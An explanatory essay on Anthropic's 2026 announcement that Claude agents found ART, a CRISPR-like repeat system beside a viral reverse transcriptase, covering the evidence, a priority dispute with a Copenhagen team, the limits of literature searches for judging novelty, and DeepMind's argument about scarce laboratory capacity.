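On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, was first noticed as an unusual pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic reported that Claude had found a similar pattern next to an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

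The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual systems built around such enzymes. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents ran 949 sessions over 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents started with about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

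The announced system came from a detour in which an agent read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noticed a repeating pattern. According to Constantin, the agent then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system matched and looked for earlier papers before it reported the find. The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. It has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

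Anthropic's own scientists then did the laboratory work. The evidence differs greatly from one part of the claim to another:

| Claim | Evidence at the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| A row of repeats lies beside the enzyme's gene | Visible in the DNA sequence |
| The repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests, and published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* |
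| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on these RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system has a particular function | Function unknown |
| Nobody had found the pattern before | Disputed within days |

In the *Staphylococcus* data, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus that makes so much of something probably uses it, but the amount does not show how. The few known systems with the same combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That makes ART a good candidate for further experiments, which could still show that it does something else. When Anthropic last updated its post, on 28 October, the function was still unknown.

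### Who saw the pattern first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the team there had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the same enzymes for four years. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports the most serious part of the objection, that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denied using those conversations.

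If Mestre's account is right, the Copenhagen team found the pattern first, however Claude came across it. It is still quite possible that Claude found it independently, because two groups that search the same kind of DNA data can notice the same repeats. The agents' logs support this explanation, since they record an agent examining the sequence directly. Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

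But an execution log can show only that an agent did not open someone's file during the recorded session, not what the model had learned in training, which could have made the agent more likely to look in the right place. Ruling that out would require searching the training data for the team's conversations. An outside auditor with access to the data could do this without publishing anything private, and the result would be more convincing than the company's own denial.

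The dispute is about whether the pattern was new and doesn't cast doubt on whether it exists. If two groups found it separately, that is further evidence for it. Similarly, earlier publications supported some of the robot scientist Adam's conclusions while making them less new.

Biologists also disagreed about whether to call the result a "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* points out that the agents had found a pattern around a known kind of enzyme but had not worked out what it does. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. But *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

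Both views fit the evidence. Reducing 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports in a day saves experts much work, and one of those reports led to a real, unexplained pattern. But people usually expect more from the discovery of an "enzyme system", and Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme was active. "Claude found an unexplained repeat pattern beside a viral enzyme" would have been accurate and much less open to dispute.

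### What a literature search cannot find

The agent searched the literature before it filed its report. But such a search can miss published work that uses different terms, and it cannot find unpublished work, such as a doctoral project in progress, a result in a laboratory notebook or a paper under review.

Suppose that of 100 patterns an AI system finds, people already know 40 and have published 20 of those. A literature search that catches 90% of the published ones removes 18, leaving 82 patterns, of which 22 (27%) are already known. A perfect search would remove all 20, but 20 of the remaining 80 (25%) would still be known. Better searching therefore helps little once most of the known patterns that remain are unpublished.

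The Penadés test is an example. If someone outside the team had asked Co-Scientist the same question in 2024, a search would not have found the team's unpublished finding, and they might have announced the answer as new. Penadés could recognise the answer only because his team had already done the experiments.

Novelty is easier to check when the output can be compared with a database. Shanehsazzadeh compared Claude's protein designs with every protein chain in the Protein Data Bank, the main public collection of protein structures. For 98% of the designs, no chain matched on 30% or more of the sequence, and the closest match for any design was 56%. This is strong evidence that the designs were not copies of proteins in that collection. The comparison does not cover companies' unpublished proteins.

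Before announcing a claim like ART, a developer could also ask specialists. It would miss some of them, and others would not want to reveal unpublished work to a competitor. Still, few groups study these enzymes closely, so a few enquiries might have found the Copenhagen team. The developer could also claim only what it had checked, as in "we found no published description", which would have remained true after Mestre came forward.

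### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

In July 2026, Google DeepMind argued that AI agents, which it calls "conjecture machines", have made hypotheses abundant and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It expects this gap to widen in most sciences. Many researchers already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need.

Its first remedy is for governments to invest in existing public laboratories and open them to more people, for example by renting out bench space or instrument time. The second is to build more automated laboratories, although these are expensive and suit only some fields. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. DeepMind has also set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce.

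DeepMind has an interest in this argument because it develops Co-Scientist, and public money for testing would make its products more valuable. The same article urges governments to give all scientists access to AI agents. The article also treats the growing number of hypotheses mainly as a reason to build more laboratories, though developers could themselves reduce the demand for testing by producing fewer, better hypotheses with reliable estimates of confidence. DeepMind acknowledges that calibrating confidence for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem, and that one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate all of it.

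Good ranking already saves some laboratory time. If Anthropic had tested only the top five proteins in each of 41 lists of 30, it would have needed 205 tests instead of 1,230 and still found binders for 13 of the 14 targets on which any design succeeded.

Laboratory capacity is also scarcer for some tests than for others. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* describes how the firm tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks, so measuring binding can keep up with a fairly productive AI system. Finding out what a protein does is much slower. Claude's agents found ART in less than a day, but Anthropic still did not know its function five weeks after the announcement.
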